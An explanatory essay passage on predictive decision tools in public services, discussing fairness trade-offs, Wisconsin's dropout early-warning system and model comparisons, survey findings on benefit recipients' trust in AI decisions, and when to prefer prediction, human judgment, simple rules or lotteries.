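In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green starts from the proof that fairness measures conflict when groups have different base rates. He argues that this conflict matters so much because of two things that designers take for granted: social conditions make the base rates differ, and the decision harms people with bad scores. Governments can change both, so Green concludes that reformers should reduce the inequality behind the scores or make the decision less harmful, instead of looking for the best compromise between measures.

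A court's tool might wrongly flag one group far more often than another. That gap is a serious injustice if a flag leads to jail, but it hardly matters if a flag leads to an offer of a lift to court.

Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) tested a change of this kind in New York, where text reminders reduced missed court dates by 21% among people summoned for minor offences. The effect could be smaller for people facing serious charges. Green's approach also has limits. A judge has to rule at tomorrow's hearing even though society is still unequal, and no reform will soon provide a kidney for everyone who needs one. Wang and colleagues leave wider criticisms of institutions out of their own case because the people who run a tool can say that changing institutions is beyond their control.

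### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

An organisation can predict well and still gain little, as happened in Wisconsin. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the state's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, race and family income, to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools were supposed to prioritise helping pupils labelled high-risk, but the state gave no firm instructions about what to do and kept no systematic record of the help pupils received.

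Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils. The risk labels helped predict who would graduate on time, since 97% of low-risk pupils did, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. To see whether the high-risk label helped pupils, the researchers compared those just on either side of its cut-off. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but the effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a 2-point loss to a 12-point gain.

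The scores could also put some disadvantaged pupils further back in the queue for help. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, the system gave White pupils scores of about 35% and non-White pupils scores of about 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would help the White pupils first.

The researchers then trained two new models. One used all the data, and the other used only facts about the pupil's school and district. They tested each on about 40,000 pupils and looked at the 11% with the lowest scores, the same share that Wisconsin labelled high-risk.

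| | Individual and school information | School and district only |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils selected (approximate) | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Did not graduate on time (approximate) | 1,720 | 1,410 |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference does not matter for choosing whom to help. If help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, about 220 more pupils will graduate, whichever group receives it. They add that the pupils picked by the school-based model had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond better to help.

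That conclusion depends on help working equally well for everyone selected. If help instead works for only one in eight of those who would otherwise not graduate on time, using the individual model would help about 215 more pupils graduate on time, and using the school-based model about 176. The school-based model also misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the pupils tested were outside its high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

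Even so, the simpler method has a practical advantage, because officials can use a list of schools, but not a list of pupils, to direct money to smaller classes and better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup that it was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The method works because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated, and the researchers warn against assuming the same of a place like New York City.

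*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) goes further and argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, partly because it stigmatises the pupils it labels. The Wisconsin results cannot confirm or refute that claim, but they show that a state can find out where help is needed without giving each child a risk score.

### What benefit recipients think

The people who choose a decision tool are rarely the people it is used to assess. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting longer, for example eight weeks, for a human official's decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of a wrongful refusal.

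Many people would accept slightly more errors for a quicker answer, but benefit recipients were more reluctant than non-recipients. Non-recipients also overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling participants they could appeal to a human official increased trust only slightly.

These choices were hypothetical, and in most of them the AI made more mistakes. A claimant might feel differently about a tool that made fewer. But many British participants preferred a human official even when the AI was just as fast and accurate. An agency that wants to know whether its claimants would accept a tool needs to ask them, because a survey of the general public will probably make the tool look more acceptable to them than it is.

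### When each option is stronger

A predictive tool is the better choice when an organisation must rank many people for something scarce and the outcome it records is close to the one it wants. The tool should also have outperformed the current process in a live trial with the staff who will use it. Choosing applicants for a first interview could meet these conditions, since the company can interview some unfamiliar candidates and learn from its mistakes. A company that uses a tool only to copy its past choices should expect a less varied workforce.

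Human judgment is better when important facts are missing from the records, or when the decision depends on something other than risk, such as how much a young offender is to blame. The Dane County judge did better than the tool. But Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, so an organisation that relies on people should test their decisions for gaps as carefully as it would test a model's.

A simple rule is often enough when a complex model predicts only slightly better. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had 137. People can also check their own case against a rule they can read. If nobody can tell which of the qualified applicants will do best, the organisation can set a minimum standard and draw lots among those who meet it. A lottery would be a poor way to set bail, because defendants in the same position have a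 strong claim to the same treatment.

Changing the decision makes the most sense when wrongly flagging someone does serious harm and the organisation can afford to help everyone. Text reminders cost little, so a court can send them to every defendant without predicting who will forget a court date. A school district with enough tutors for one pupil in ten still has to choose, but it can start with the schools where most pupils need a tutor.
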